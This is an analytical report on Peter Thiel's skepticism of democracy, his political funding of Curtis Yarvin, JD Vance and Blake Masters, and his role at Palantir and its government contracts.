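# Peter Thiel's skepticism of democracy and the debate over Thiel's political influence

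## What has Peter Thiel said about democracy?

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He also co-founded Founders Fund, a venture capital firm, and Palantir, which sells data software to governments and businesses. He still chairs Palantir's board. He gives money to political candidates and causes, and writes and lectures on political philosophy and religion.

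In *The Education of a Libertarian*, a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Much of the argument about his politics starts from this essay. Critics have quoted the sentence ever since as a rejection of self-government. A more charitable reading is that a libertarian (someone who believes the state should interfere as little as possible with people's property, trade and private choices) had grown tired of losing. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what Thiel meant by "freedom" and how he reached such a strong conclusion.

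### The 2009 essay

Cato Unbound is an online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington. Its lead essay for April 2009 was by Patri Friedman, who ran the Seasteading Institute. Seasteading means founding self-governing settlements at sea, outside the territory of existing states. Friedman argued that libertarian activists overrate persuasion, campaigning and teaching as though enough argument would change policy. He thought they would do better to build working examples of a freer society, which would let some libertarians live more freely straight away and put competitive pressure on existing governments. Thiel wrote one of the three replies and sided with Friedman.

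Thiel opens by declaring his commitment to "authentic human freedom as a precondition for the highest good" and his opposition to confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives and the belief that everyone must die. As a Stanford undergraduate in the late 1980s, he started a student newspaper to challenge campus orthodoxy. The paper helped undo the university's speech codes, but Thiel compares the effort to trench warfare and thinks it mostly reached people who already agreed. As a lawyer and trader in Manhattan in the 1990s, he found that the smartest free-market people he knew had given up on politics, because "capitalism simply is not that popular with the crowd".

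The 2008 financial crisis turned this pessimism into a settled view. In Thiel's account, government guarantees had encouraged reckless borrowing, and the government then responded by borrowing more and expanding its own role. He concluded that if the public could draw the wrong lesson from a failure on that scale, educating the body politic had become "a fool's errand".

Thiel then writes that the depression of 1920–21 was the last one in which the US government did not intervene on a massive scale. He says it was short and sharp, that a boom followed, and that the 1920s were the last decade in which an American could be "genuinely optimistic about politics". In the passage that made the essay notorious, he argues that since 1920 the growth in the number of welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women have turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron. He calls both groups "notoriously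 tough for libertarians".

What he recommends is exit, which means leaving a political system or building an alternative outside it, instead of changing it by voting or persuasion. Nowhere does he propose to abolish elections or seize a government. He looks at three places where exit might happen:

- Cyberspace is the nearest. PayPal's founders wanted to create a world currency free of government control, and Facebook lets people form communities that ignore borders. The trouble is that these worlds are virtual, so the escape may be "more imaginary than real".
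- Outer space has no limit, but rockets had advanced little since the 1960s. Thiel expected nothing like the libertarian colonies of science fiction before the second half of this century.
- The oceans lie in between. He thought the technology less certain than the internet and much more realistic than space travel, and close to affordable.

He ends with a "deadly race between politics and technology", whose outcome may rest on one person who builds "the machinery of freedom".

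The "escape" Thiel proposed in 2009 was partly a way of changing other people's politics without asking them. A floating town's rules would apply only to people who chose to move there, but a private currency that ended governments' control of money would change life for everyone, including people who had voted for the old arrangement. Thiel also hoped that new online worlds would "force change on the existing social and political order".

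Seasteading has not provided an exit. Thiel first gave to the Seasteading Institute in 2008, donating $500,000. Cavanaugh (2011) listed the institute among the causes Thiel had funded, in an interview with him about "exit rights" for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. In January 2017 the institute agreed with French Polynesia to explore building a floating settlement in a lagoon, but residents objected and the government let the agreement lapse the following year. Thiel told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the engineering was not yet feasible and that such settlements were far in the future. Rocketry has advanced much faster, although he had ranked it as the more distant prospect.

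### The remark about women's votes

Most of the early reaction was to the sentence about women, not to seasteading. Jason Kuznicki of Cato Unbound defended Thiel over the sentence, and the blogger djw quoted that defence at length in *libertarians and women* to attack it. Kuznicki explained that he had wanted to see a radical branch of libertarianism "publicly confront its critics". He argued that Thiel had said only that women tend to favour policies Thiel opposes, which Kuznicki considered regrettable but generally true. Thiel could have picked his words better, Kuznicki said, but was far from demanding an end to women's suffrage.

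djw thought this reading was far too generous, since nobody would extend it to a writer who lamented emancipation because of how Black Americans vote. The more interesting objection is that even the narrow reading doesn't explain why Thiel picked women. War has arguably done more than welfare to enlarge the state, and men are easier to persuade to support war. Men are also more likely to support socially conservative restrictions on liberty. One could write the same column about almost any large bloc of American voters, because hardly any are libertarian.

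Kuznicki is right that Thiel did not write that anyone should lose the vote, but djw's argument is stronger. If nearly every group of voters disappoints libertarians, the problem Thiel describes lies with the electorate as a whole, and women's suffrage explains very little of it.

Thiel answered in May with *Your Suffrage Isn’t in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* in Cato Unbound, which also attached the response to the original essay. He called the disputed sentence a "commonplace statistical observation" about the gender gap in voting. He wrote that it would be absurd to suggest that women will lose the vote or that this would solve anything, and that he did not want any class of people disenfranchised. Yet he had "little hope that voting will make things better", and he argued that other rights were under attack: Americans went to prison for mild drugs, and their government tortured people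 and forced Americans to bail out reckless financial companies. He described politics as interfering in other people's lives without their consent.

In the note, Thiel rejects one inference, that women should lose the vote. He does not retract the rest of the essay, including the claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible. A year after the essay, a critic in Slate dismissed his philosophy as "puerile libertarianism, infused with futurist fantasy", judging Thiel more than answering his argument.

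### Does the argument work?

The weakest point in Thiel's argument is his use of the word "freedom". He starts with a broad ideal, but nearly all his evidence is economic: debt, bailouts, welfare and the response to depressions. This fits his account in Big Think's *Why Peter Thiel is a Libertarian*, where he calls himself "a fairly staunch libertarian", chiefly meaning that he favours free-market economics, though he adds that he is more liberal on most social issues. If freedom is mainly free markets and low taxes, then voters who choose a public pension reduce freedom by definition.

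Someone who also counts the right to vote, equality before the law and freedom from arbitrary arrest as parts of freedom will judge the same ninety years differently. Between 1920 and 2009, Black Americans in the South won the ability to vote in practice, and Congress outlawed segregation in public places. These were large gains in liberty, and democratic politics did much to bring them about. Thiel's own note in May makes the narrow definition of freedom harder to defend, because the torture and imprisonment for drug use it mentions are plainly violations of freedom and have no obvious connection with welfare recipients or women voters.

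The essay also treats democracy as whatever the majority wants. In a liberal democracy, free elections choose the government, while courts, individual rights and a free press limit it. Those limits exist because people noticed long ago that majorities can threaten liberty. Daily Friend (2026), a hostile account that sees Thiel as an example of libertarians turning authoritarian, grants that he was not the first to notice this tension and says libertarians were jolted by the conclusion he drew from it. Thiel never explains why constitutional limits cannot protect liberty from majorities.

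Thiel moves from "voters often choose redistribution" to "incompatible", which would mean that freedom and democracy cannot exist together. His premises support only the weaker claim that American majorities in the twentieth century tended to want more government than a libertarian does. He could argue more ambitiously that each new programme creates beneficiaries who will vote to keep it, so the state can only grow and markets eventually lose. But that prediction has held up poorly. The top rate of US federal income tax was 91 percent for most of the 1950s, and elected politicians had cut it to 35 percent by the time Thiel wrote. Democracy had moved a long way in his direction on confiscatory taxes, the first thing he says he opposes.

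His leading example, the 2008 bank rescue, does not clearly support his point either. Congress did pass it, but the House of Representatives first voted it down, after many members had heard from angry constituents who opposed it. If anything, elected officials did more for the banks than much of the public wanted.

The dates are also a problem for Thiel's argument. The Nineteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying women the vote, took effect in August 1920, so American women could vote nationally throughout the decade that Thiel praises as the last good one for capitalist democracy. They voted in the elections of Warren Harding, Calvin Coolidge and Herbert Hoover, and the Congresses of those years cut the top income tax rate from 73 to 25 percent.

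Thiel could reply that women's suffrage took effect gradually, as more women began voting and politicians learned to compete for their votes. Even if true, that would explain only why government spending grew, and a country can have a larger government and still have a market economy.

Testing the stronger claim requires comparing countries, and that evidence points against Thiel. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, both heroes to libertarians, held that political freedom does not last without economic freedom. The long-established democracies of North America and western Europe all have market economies, while the Soviet Union, which abolished most private enterprise, allowed no contested elections for most of its history. Democracy and markets commonly exist together, and capitalist democracy, which Thiel called an oxymoron, is the norm in rich countries. This pattern does not establish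 whether democracy encourages markets or markets encourage democracy.

### Views before and after the essay

In 2004, five years before that essay, Thiel wrote a more radical text, "The Straussian Moment", which has little to do with taxes. He wrote it for a Stanford symposium with the French thinker René Girard, who held that people copy one another's desires, which leads them into rivalry and violence. Thiel argues that the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a weakness in Enlightenment political thought, which had set aside hard questions about religion and human nature for the sake of peace and commerce. He draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. He also notes that the checks and balances of the US constitution stop any single ambitious person from rebuilding the republic. He looks for ways to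 act outside the ordinary legal system, such as cooperation between secret intelligence services, which he prefers to the endless debates of the United Nations.

A critic in The New Republic's *Peter Thiel’s Twisted Vision for the Trump Presidency* calls this position "counter-Enlightenment", and the label seems fair. The position is also odd for a libertarian, who would normally fear secret services more than parliamentary speeches. The essay makes it harder to accept the charitable reading of 2009 as a complete account, because Thiel's impatience with public deliberation predated the financial crisis and had other sources.

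In *Make Ticker Tape Parades Great Again*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in December 2021, Thiel discussed when the wisdom of crowds turns into madness. He said democracy assumes that 51 percent are more likely to be right than 49. A 70–30 vote may be even better, he said, but at 99.9 percent "you're in North Korea". In his account, as the majority grows, agreement at some point becomes evidence of fear rather than truth. He contrasted Greek and Enlightenment rationalism, which trusts a community of wise people, with the Bible, where he claimed the unanimous crowd is always wrong.

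This argument differs from the one Thiel made in 2009, and it is better. Any liberal democrat could accept its defence of dissent, and an ordinary contested election easily passes the test. His examples of collective madness were mostly about officials and experts: pandemic advice on masks, what he called twenty years of lies about nation-building in Afghanistan, and the Federal Reserve's slowness to notice inflation. On inflation he sided with ordinary shoppers, who could see the truth in their grocery bills, whereas in 2009 he had complained of an "unthinking demos".

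In the same conversation, he looked back at his libertarianism with some irony. He said a good reason for the label was that he believed in less government and more individual rights, and a bad reason was that it was a "somewhat cowardly" way of admitting that one would never win. Silicon Valley had tolerated his support for the libertarian Republican Ron Paul in 2008 and 2012, he said, but supporting Donald Trump was much more dangerous. These remarks mark a real change from his earlier advice to escape politics, although he kept the libertarian label.

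From 2024 Thiel extended his argument about a single unanimous crowd to a world state, and he began to speak publicly about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. In a two-part Hoover Institution interview, he and the host, Peter Robinson, discussed novels from around 1900 in which a charismatic figure becomes ruler of the world, in one case by election. The novelists never explained how such a person could gain that much power. Thiel thinks it is now possible to imagine this happening through fear. In his view, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence give people a reason to accept one authority strong enough to stop them, so a ruler could win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety.

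Fortune (2026) traces how the idea spread through four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, leaked audio in the *Washington Post* that October, an essay in the religious journal *First Things*, a repeat of the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, and then a second essay. *Armageddon oder Antichrist?*, from the German-language newsletter rftjon (2026), describes another closed talk in January at the Académie des sciences morales et politiques in Paris. Thiel argued that the Antichrist might have looked like a mad scientist in earlier centuries, but in this one would be someone who wants to stop science. In the leaked audio, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone, as people of that type. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026 that the pope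 was "working for the Chinese Communists".

Thiel's theological argument recognisably continues his 2009 concern with exit, since a world state would leave nowhere to go. Anyone who values liberal democracy also has reason to fear such a state, so this part of his thinking is not hostile to democracy in itself. His account of how fear would lead to a world state is doubtful. Governments have regulated nuclear technology through treaties and international inspections for more than half a century because of the same kind of fear, and no world government has resulted. Thiel would need to explain why rules for AI should end differently.

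Thiel's latest general account of democracy's troubles is about economic growth. He discussed the connection between growth and violence in July 2019, on the podcast recorded in The Portal Wiki's *1*. He returned to growth in September 2026 in a conversation with Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, which honoured Thiel in Berlin that month. In his account, one group can gain without another losing while people expect the economy to grow, but once they stop expecting it, politics becomes a fight over fixed shares and voters turn to extreme parties. He criticised one of the parties that benefit, the nationalist Alternative for Germany, telling Döpfner that it was "wrong on all three" of Ukraine, Israel and China, as Earle (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel*. According to Brussels Signal's *Peter Thiel calls much of the media a ‘left-wing hate factory’* (2026),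 he also complained in Berlin that the media were "nowhere near as free as we would like", which at least appeals to a liberal democratic standard.

The growth argument nearly reverses the one Thiel made in 2009. He argued then that voters kept capitalism from flourishing, whereas he now argues that a lack of growth makes voters behave badly. Both could be true, with each problem making the other worse. But the newer argument implies that democracy could work tolerably well if the economy grew fast enough, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible. Thiel has not tried to reconcile the two, and he does not retract the earlier claim in any of these later statements.

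## What did Thiel's funding of Yarvin, Vance and Masters achieve?

Thiel has funded three people whom critics often mention when discussing his views on democracy. His venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in a software company co-founded by Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace American democracy with a kind of monarchy. Thiel also employed JD Vance and Blake Masters, and he spent about $15 million supporting each man's 2022 campaign for the US Senate. Yarvin's software never attracted many users, Vance is now vice president, and Masters has lost two elections. It is hard to determine how far Thiel's money caused any of these outcomes.

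### Yarvin and Tlon

Yarvin began blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. His posts shaped neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and wants to run the state like a company under one executive. *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin* (Kofman, 2025), the Spanish version of a *New Yorker* profile, describes his programme, in which a chief executive would take absolute power, sell the public schools, destroy the universities, abolish the press and dismiss the civil service. Yarvin's slogan for the dismissals is RAGE, short for "retire all government employees".

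Yarvin wanted countries to eventually split into small sovereign corporations, each with its own ruler. A secret board would choose the ruler and could remove him. Its members would hold cryptographic keys that could switch off the government's weapons if he turned the army on them. Nobody else would vote, and people who disliked their state could only move to another.

This is a much harsher form of exit than Thiel's floating towns, which would have left existing democracies in place. The right to leave is weak protection against an absolute ruler, who can close the border, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall. Yarvin replies that a ruler who owns a country has no reason to plunder it. He took that argument from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who told Kofman that he remembered meeting Yarvin at a small gathering in Thiel's house. Thiel had invited Hoppe there to present his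 ideas.

Yarvin co-founded Tlon in 2013 to develop Urbit, a personal computing and network system that he had been designing for about a decade. Urbit is meant to let people keep their own data and connect directly, without a large company in between. Each user owns a permanent digital identity, which can be bought and sold. Identities are ranked, with "galaxies" at the top, then "stars", then the "planets" intended for ordinary users. Some critics call this digital feudalism, though the ranks carry no authority outside Urbit's own network.

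Black reports in *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley's Extreme Factions* that Founders Fund and another large venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, both invested in Urbit. One of Yarvin's partners had already received $100,000 from Thiel in 2011. Kofman puts total investment in Urbit at an estimated $30 million but gives no separate figure for Founders Fund.

Urbit has done badly as a product. According to CoinDesk (2024), the price of an Urbit star fell from about $27,000 in late 2021 to a little over $1,000 in August 2024. In *A Founder's Farewell*, Yarvin (2019) announced in January 2019 that he had resigned as chief technology officer, board member and voting shareholder. His family kept a non-voting minority stake in Tlon and a few thousand stars. He returned to the project in 2024, after its board dismissed the foundation's director.

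The investment doesn't seem to have helped Yarvin spread his politics, and may have hindered him. He largely stopped updating his political blog in 2013, when he turned to Urbit. He started a newsletter under his own name in 2020, after leaving Tlon, and became a regular guest on right-wing podcasts. Kofman writes that Yarvin no longer had to worry about frightening investors.

### Did Yarvin influence Thiel?

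The best-known evidence is a boast Yarvin made in emails to Milo Yiannopoulos, a former editor at the right-wing site Breitbart, which were leaked and published by BuzzFeed News in 2017. Shortly after the 2016 election, Yarvin told Yiannopoulos that he had been "coaching Thiel" and had watched the results at Thiel's house. When Yiannopoulos replied that Thiel needed guidance on politics, Yarvin said he needed less than one might think: "He's fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully." Thiel declined to comment. Yarvin had good reason to exaggerate his importance to Thiel, and his reply to Yiannopoulos undercut his claim to be coaching him.

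The private messages that Kofman read are better evidence, because they include Thiel's own words. In 2014 Thiel asked Yarvin how dangerous it would be for people to link the two of them, and consoled himself that opponents who alleged such links would sound like conspiracy theorists. Before a book tour that year, he asked Yarvin how to deflect questions about bringing more women into technology. So the two were friends, and Thiel worried about how the friendship would look in public. But the advice he sought was about handling journalists, which is little evidence of what he thinks of monarchy.

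Kofman dates Thiel's turn towards Yarvin's views to around the 2009 essay, but the chronology makes that doubtful. Yarvin praised the essay on his blog in May 2009, and the two met in person only later. Thiel could have been reading the blog earlier, but he was already impatient with public deliberation in 2004, three years before Yarvin began blogging. The simpler explanation is that both men distrusted democracy before they met.

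Thiel has also rejected Yarvin's programme on the record. He told Barton Gellman, who profiled him for *The Atlantic* in November 2023, that he didn't think it would work and expected the result to look like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. He said it would be bad for individual rights and would not even speed up science and technology. Thiel had an obvious motive to distance himself, given his worries in 2014. Still, his objection is specific, and it fits his long-standing fear of a state that nobody can escape.

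Thiel's investment in Yarvin's company, Tlon, does not prove that he shares Yarvin's monarchism, because venture investors buy shares in companies they hope will grow, whatever the founder thinks about government. If investing in a company meant sharing its founder's politics, Thiel's early stake in Facebook would make him a supporter of Mark Zuckerberg's campaign for more immigration.

Payments for Yarvin's political writing, or an internal memo that gave his politics as a reason to invest, would be better evidence that Thiel agreed with Yarvin. Thiel himself arguing for an idea distinctive to Yarvin, such as an unelected ruler, would be stronger evidence still. The closest thing on record is that in 2021 Thiel helped finance a film festival in New York at which Yarvin read poems, which is weak evidence.

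Thiel probably helped Yarvin more through introductions than through the investment. Kofman reports that Yarvin met Vance through Thiel in 2015. Yarvin himself gives less credit to powerful friends. He told the *New York Times* that his ideas spread mostly through political staffers who spend a lot of time online, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*.

### The careers and statements of Vance and Masters

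Vance first heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011, and later called the talk the most significant moment of his time there. He worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and became famous in 2016 with his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*. Thiel then backed Narya, the venture firm Vance started in Ohio.

Masters was closer to Thiel. He took Thiel's class at Stanford in 2012 and posted detailed notes online, which the two turned into a bestselling book about start-ups, *Zero to One*. He then became chief operating officer of Thiel Capital and president of the Thiel Foundation, and kept both jobs until March 2022, eight months into his Senate campaign.

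Daily Kos' *The Thought Leader of the Tech Bro Monarchist Fascist Movement* (2022), a hostile blog post that draws on reporting by Vox, notes that Vance and Masters had both cited Yarvin's views favourably. Masters told one audience about a friend's acronym, RAGE, which stands for "Retire All Government Employees". In a 2021 campaign advertisement, he said he thought Trump had won the 2020 election, which Trump had lost. He later removed a similar claim from his website.

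On a podcast in September 2021, Vance mentioned Yarvin and said that if Trump returned to office, he should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and civil servant and replace them with "our people". Vance said Trump should defy the courts if they tried to stop him. At a conference that year, Kofman reports, Vance said that a normal Ohio voter does not read Mencius Moldbug but would absolutely agree with the general direction he and his allies wanted for public policy.

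Vance has since defended the remarks as a point about democracy. He told Politico in 2024 that an elected president must be able to control government staff, and that a Supreme Court ruling against this would itself be the constitutional crisis, whatever the president did in response.

This is far from the position of Yarvin, who would abolish elections. Many conservative lawyers also believe that the constitution lets a president dismiss far more officials than current law allows. But under Vance's remedy, a president would obey only the rulings he considers legitimate, so no court could bind him. Liberal democracy depends on courts that can rule against the winner of an election.

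One also cannot simply trace the idea of dismissing civil servants from Yarvin through Thiel's money to Vance. In October 2020, almost a year before Vance's podcast appearance, Trump signed an order that would have made many civil servants easier to dismiss. And donors tend to choose candidates who already agree with them, so shared opinions are weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

### What did the money buy in 2022?

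US law capped an individual's gift to a Senate campaign at $2,900 per election in 2022. Thiel gave his millions to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Federal Election Commission records list $10 million from him to Protect Ohio Values, the group supporting Vance, in March 2021. The next month he gave $10 million to Saving Arizona, the group supporting Masters. Further gifts in 2022 brought each total to about $15 million. Kofman calls the Ohio sum the largest donation to a single candidate in the history of Congress.

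The Ohio group also found a way around the ban on coordinating with Vance's campaign. Politico reported that the group posted polling and research on an obscure public web page, where the campaign could read them.

Vance won the Republican primary in Ohio with 32 percent of the vote, and Masters won the one in Arizona with about 40 percent. In November Vance won his seat by 6.1 points and Masters lost by 4.9. Thiel had given about the same amount to support each of them that year, so his money alone could not guarantee a seat. But the two contests differed in other ways, so the results don't show that the money was decisive in Ohio or useless in Arizona.

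The biggest difference between Vance's and Masters's races was the state. Trump had won Ohio by 8 points in 2020 and lost Arizona by 0.3, a gap of a little over 8 points. Vance's margin was 11 points better than Masters's, so about three quarters of that difference existed before either man entered politics. Vance was also running for an open seat, while Masters faced a well-funded incumbent, Mark Kelly.

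Neither Vance nor Masters looks strong compared with other Republicans on the same ballot. Ohio re-elected its Republican governor by 25 points. In Arizona, the Republican state treasurer won comfortably, while Masters received fewer votes than any other Republican running statewide.

Vance had a second major backer in the general election, and Masters largely did not. A super PAC allied with Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, spent roughly $30 million in Ohio but cancelled its television advertising for Masters. Its head said Masters had produced the worst focus group results he had ever seen. Thiel's biographer, Max Chafkin, told The New Republic that the standoff between McConnell and Thiel had put both men in a difficult position. Anyone who credits Thiel's money for the Ohio seat has to explain why McConnell's deserves less credit.

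In the primaries, it is hard to separate the effect of Thiel's money from that of Trump's endorsement, because Vance and Masters had both. Two other races help a little. In 2020 Kris Kobach sought the Republican nomination for a Senate seat in Kansas, and TechYes reports that Thiel gave $850,000 to a super PAC that raised almost nothing from anyone else. In 2024 Masters ran for a US House seat in Arizona without Thiel's millions.

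| Race | Thiel's super PAC money | Trump's endorsement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobach, Kansas Senate, 2020 | At least $850,000 | None in the primary | Lost primary |
| Vance, Ohio Senate, 2022 | About $15 million | Yes | Won primary and seat |
| Masters, Arizona Senate, 2022 | About $15 million | Yes | Won primary, lost general election |
| Masters, Arizona House, 2024 | None reported | Trump first backed a rival, then both | Lost primary |

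The results suggest that Trump's endorsement mattered more than Thiel's money, though four races are far too few to prove it, and Kobach received much less than the others. The timing in Ohio also suggests this. Fox News polls had Vance at 11 percent in early March 2022, a year after Thiel's first $10 million donation. Trump endorsed him in mid-April, and by late April Vance led with 23 percent.

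Thiel also helped Vance get Trump's endorsement. Vance had called himself a "never Trump guy" in 2016, and Thiel took him to meet Trump in Florida in early 2021. Trump thought Thiel owed him something in return. According to Gellman, Trump asked Thiel for $10 million in 2023 and reminded him of his endorsements of Vance and Masters, but Thiel refused.

Research on campaigns gives a better idea of what the advertising could have done. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero, because most voters already know which party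 they prefer and one more leaflet does not change that. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose.

This evidence applies only partly to Thiel's funding, because most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and home visits, and none tested giving $15 million to an unknown candidate. Thiel's first gift to the Ohio group came months before Vance formally declared, and the experiments cannot measure whether such early money persuades someone to run, attracts other donors or keeps a struggling campaign alive.

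Thiel's money probably mattered most before the general elections. It helped make two men who had never held office into serious candidates, and it kept Vance in the race long enough for Trump to choose him. The case that it won many votes in November is much weaker. Vance would not be vice president without his Senate seat, so Thiel can claim some part in that too, but Trump made the decisive choices in both 2022 and 2024.

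### Thiel's giving before and after 2022

Thiel had earlier spent far less on Trump. According to BuzzFeed News, he gave $1.25 million in October 2016, a week after a recording emerged in which Trump boasted about sexually assaulting women. Few people in Silicon Valley supported Trump, and Thiel got a place on the team preparing the new administration. He and Masters proposed about 150 people for government jobs. Trump's team accepted only a few, and Chafkin reports that some were too extreme even for the most extreme members of Trump's circle.

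Thiel later told Gellman that the first Trump administration had been crazier and more dangerous than he expected, and that it struggled to make even basic parts of the government work. He did not donate in the 2024 elections, so Vance was elected vice president, his greatest political success, without new money from Thiel.

Thiel has since returned to political giving on a smaller scale. In December 2025 he gave $3 million to a California business group fighting a proposed tax on billionaires, according to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel makes his biggest donation in years* (2026). In February 2026 he gave $1.5 million to Club for Growth Action, a super PAC that campaigns against high taxes and regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026). Club for Growth Action had backed one of Vance's rivals in the 2022 Ohio primary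 and run advertisements about Vance's old criticisms of Trump. These gifts seem to reflect a rich man's dislike of taxes, and they fit the free-market libertarianism Thiel held in 2009 better than Yarvin's support for monarchy.

They are also small beside what others now spend. Republican-leaning donors gave $880 million in the first half of 2026 and Democratic-leaning donors $290 million, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that Fortune (2026) cites. The investor George Soros and his son Alex had given about $102.8 million to Democratic causes for the 2026 elections. Thiel's gift to the Club for Growth is less than 0.2 percent of the Republican total. He stood out in 2021 because he gave large sums early to two people who had hardly any other funders.

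### Thiel and Vice President Vance

There is little public evidence about Thiel's current access to Vance. Politico reported, and Kofman retells, that Vance attended a party at Thiel's Washington house two nights before the January 2025 inauguration, where Vance jokingly greeted Yarvin as a reactionary fascist. The three men were therefore on friendly terms as Vance took office, but this does not show that Thiel has shaped any decision Vance has made since. The White House does not publish its visitor logs, so outsiders cannot tell how often the two meet or what they discuss.

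Vance has taken several positions that Thiel probably would not have chosen for him. In *Zero to One*, Thiel praises monopoly as a reward for invention, but as a senator Vance praised Lina Khan, the regulator who led the Biden administration's cases against large technology companies. He also joined striking car workers on a picket line.

In February 2025 Vance met the leader of Alternative for Germany and attacked other German parties for refusing to work with it. Thiel has since criticised the party, partly for its stance on Ukraine. Vance has opposed American aid to Ukraine since his Senate campaign.

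They also differ over religion. Vance became a Catholic in 2019 and credits Thiel with helping lead him back to Christianity. But in the private lectures of September 2025, Thiel worried that Vance was too close to the pope and said he hoped to hear of more fights between the two men.

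## Does Palantir give Thiel power over government?

Thiel has chaired Palantir since 2003, and the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities use its software. Critics argue that this gives a man who doubts democracy influence over the state. The software probably makes agencies more powerful. But Thiel shares control of the company with two other founders, the agencies decide whom to search for, and no public evidence shows him directing how any government uses the software.

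### What the software does

Palantir sells software that connects records a customer already holds. A large agency may keep its files in dozens of systems that cannot be searched together. The software connects these systems to a shared model, which Palantir calls an "ontology", that represents the data as linked people, places, vehicles and events. Staff can search everything at once, follow the links, and act in the same program, for instance by opening a case or assigning a team. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes two main products: Gotham, built for defence and intelligence work, and Foundry, which companies and many government agencies use. A newer product connects the same data to AI language models from other companies.

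Suppose Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to find a man who has overstayed his visa. His visa application and border crossings are in separate systems, a health agency has a recent address, and a police force has a record of his car. An officer working by hand would have to request each file and work out whether they all concern the same man. If the records are linked, the officer can bring up a single profile with one search and add him to an arrest list.

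ICE's real tools seem close to this. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on a Palantir tool called ELITE, which puts possible deportation targets on a map, provides a dossier on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department.

Mistakes also spread through linked records, because a wrong match can attach one man's deportation order to another man's address. Palantir argues that better data makes wrongful enforcement less likely. That may be true, but outsiders would need error rates to check it.

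### Who controls Palantir?

Alex Karp, the chief executive, runs Palantir day to day, and Thiel leads the board that oversees Karp. Both benefit from founder control, a stock structure that gives a company's founders a far larger portion of the votes than of the shares. According to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Thiel, Karp and the company's president, Stephen Cohen, together control 49.999999 percent of the votes but own about 7 percent of the shares. A special class of stock makes up the difference, and its votes rise automatically if the founders' other holdings shrink. The arrangement can last until the last of the three dies, which could be decades away because Cohen is in his forties.

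Thiel cannot control this block of votes alone, because any two of Thiel, Karp and Cohen decide how it votes. Thiel's shares carry 7.9 percent of the company's votes, Karp's 11.4 percent and Cohen's 3 percent. If Karp and Cohen agreed, they could outvote Thiel and decide how about three quarters of his own votes are cast. He has kept the rest, 1.9 percent of the company's total, outside the agreement to vote as he likes.

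Outside shareholders have little chance of outvoting Palantir's founders. In June 2026 a Catholic order asked shareholders to back a published assessment of how the company's products affect human rights. PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a page from a UN-backed investor network, records 12.47 percent of votes in favour. A statement from the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026) puts support among "non-insider" shareholders at 56 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the founders cast half the votes, all against, then 12.47 percent overall is only about a quarter of the remaining votes. On the same assumption, even 56 percent of the outside vote would have been only 28 percent of the total.

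The New York City Comptroller, who oversees the city's pension investments, argues in *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* that this structure puts more responsibility on the independent directors. Four of the seven directors count as independent under stock exchange rules, though one was among Palantir's first employees.

With one other founder's support, Thiel could almost certainly choose the board, which can replace the chief executive, drop a product or turn down a customer. Palantir says it has refused work for government agencies in China over human rights, so its leaders have a say in which governments get the software. They have no say in whom a customer investigates, because agency staff run the searches on the agency's own data. Secrecy laws also often stop the company from discussing the work.

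The founders could put the most pressure on a government by threatening to withdraw the software, since an agency that had built its work around Palantir would struggle to replace it quickly. Such a threat could disrupt the government's work, but it would be a poor way to control what the government does, and it would endanger a large part of Palantir's income.

### The main US contracts of 2025 and 2026

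The values of the largest recent deals come from the agencies' own notices and announcements, except for the Homeland Security agreement, whose value *Wired* reported from procurement documents.

| Date | Customer | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ICE | About $30 million | ImmigrationOS, for choosing whom to arrest and tracking cases and departures |
| May 2025 | Defense Department | Ceiling raised by $795 million, to about $1.3 billion | Maven, which uses AI to help find military targets |
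| July 2025 | Army | Up to $10 billion over ten years | One agreement replacing 75 contracts |
| December 2025 | Navy | $448 million | Managing shipbuilding and its suppliers |
| February 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $1 billion | Simpler purchasing for ICE and the department's other agencies |

The Army and Homeland Security figures are maximums that neither customer has promised to spend. ImmigrationOS is the smallest deal in the table, but critics mention it most, so a contract's value is a poor guide to its political importance.

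Government customers supplied 54 percent of Palantir's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports that the US government paid the company $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier and about 41 percent of all revenue. American businesses paid slightly more than the US government for the first time.

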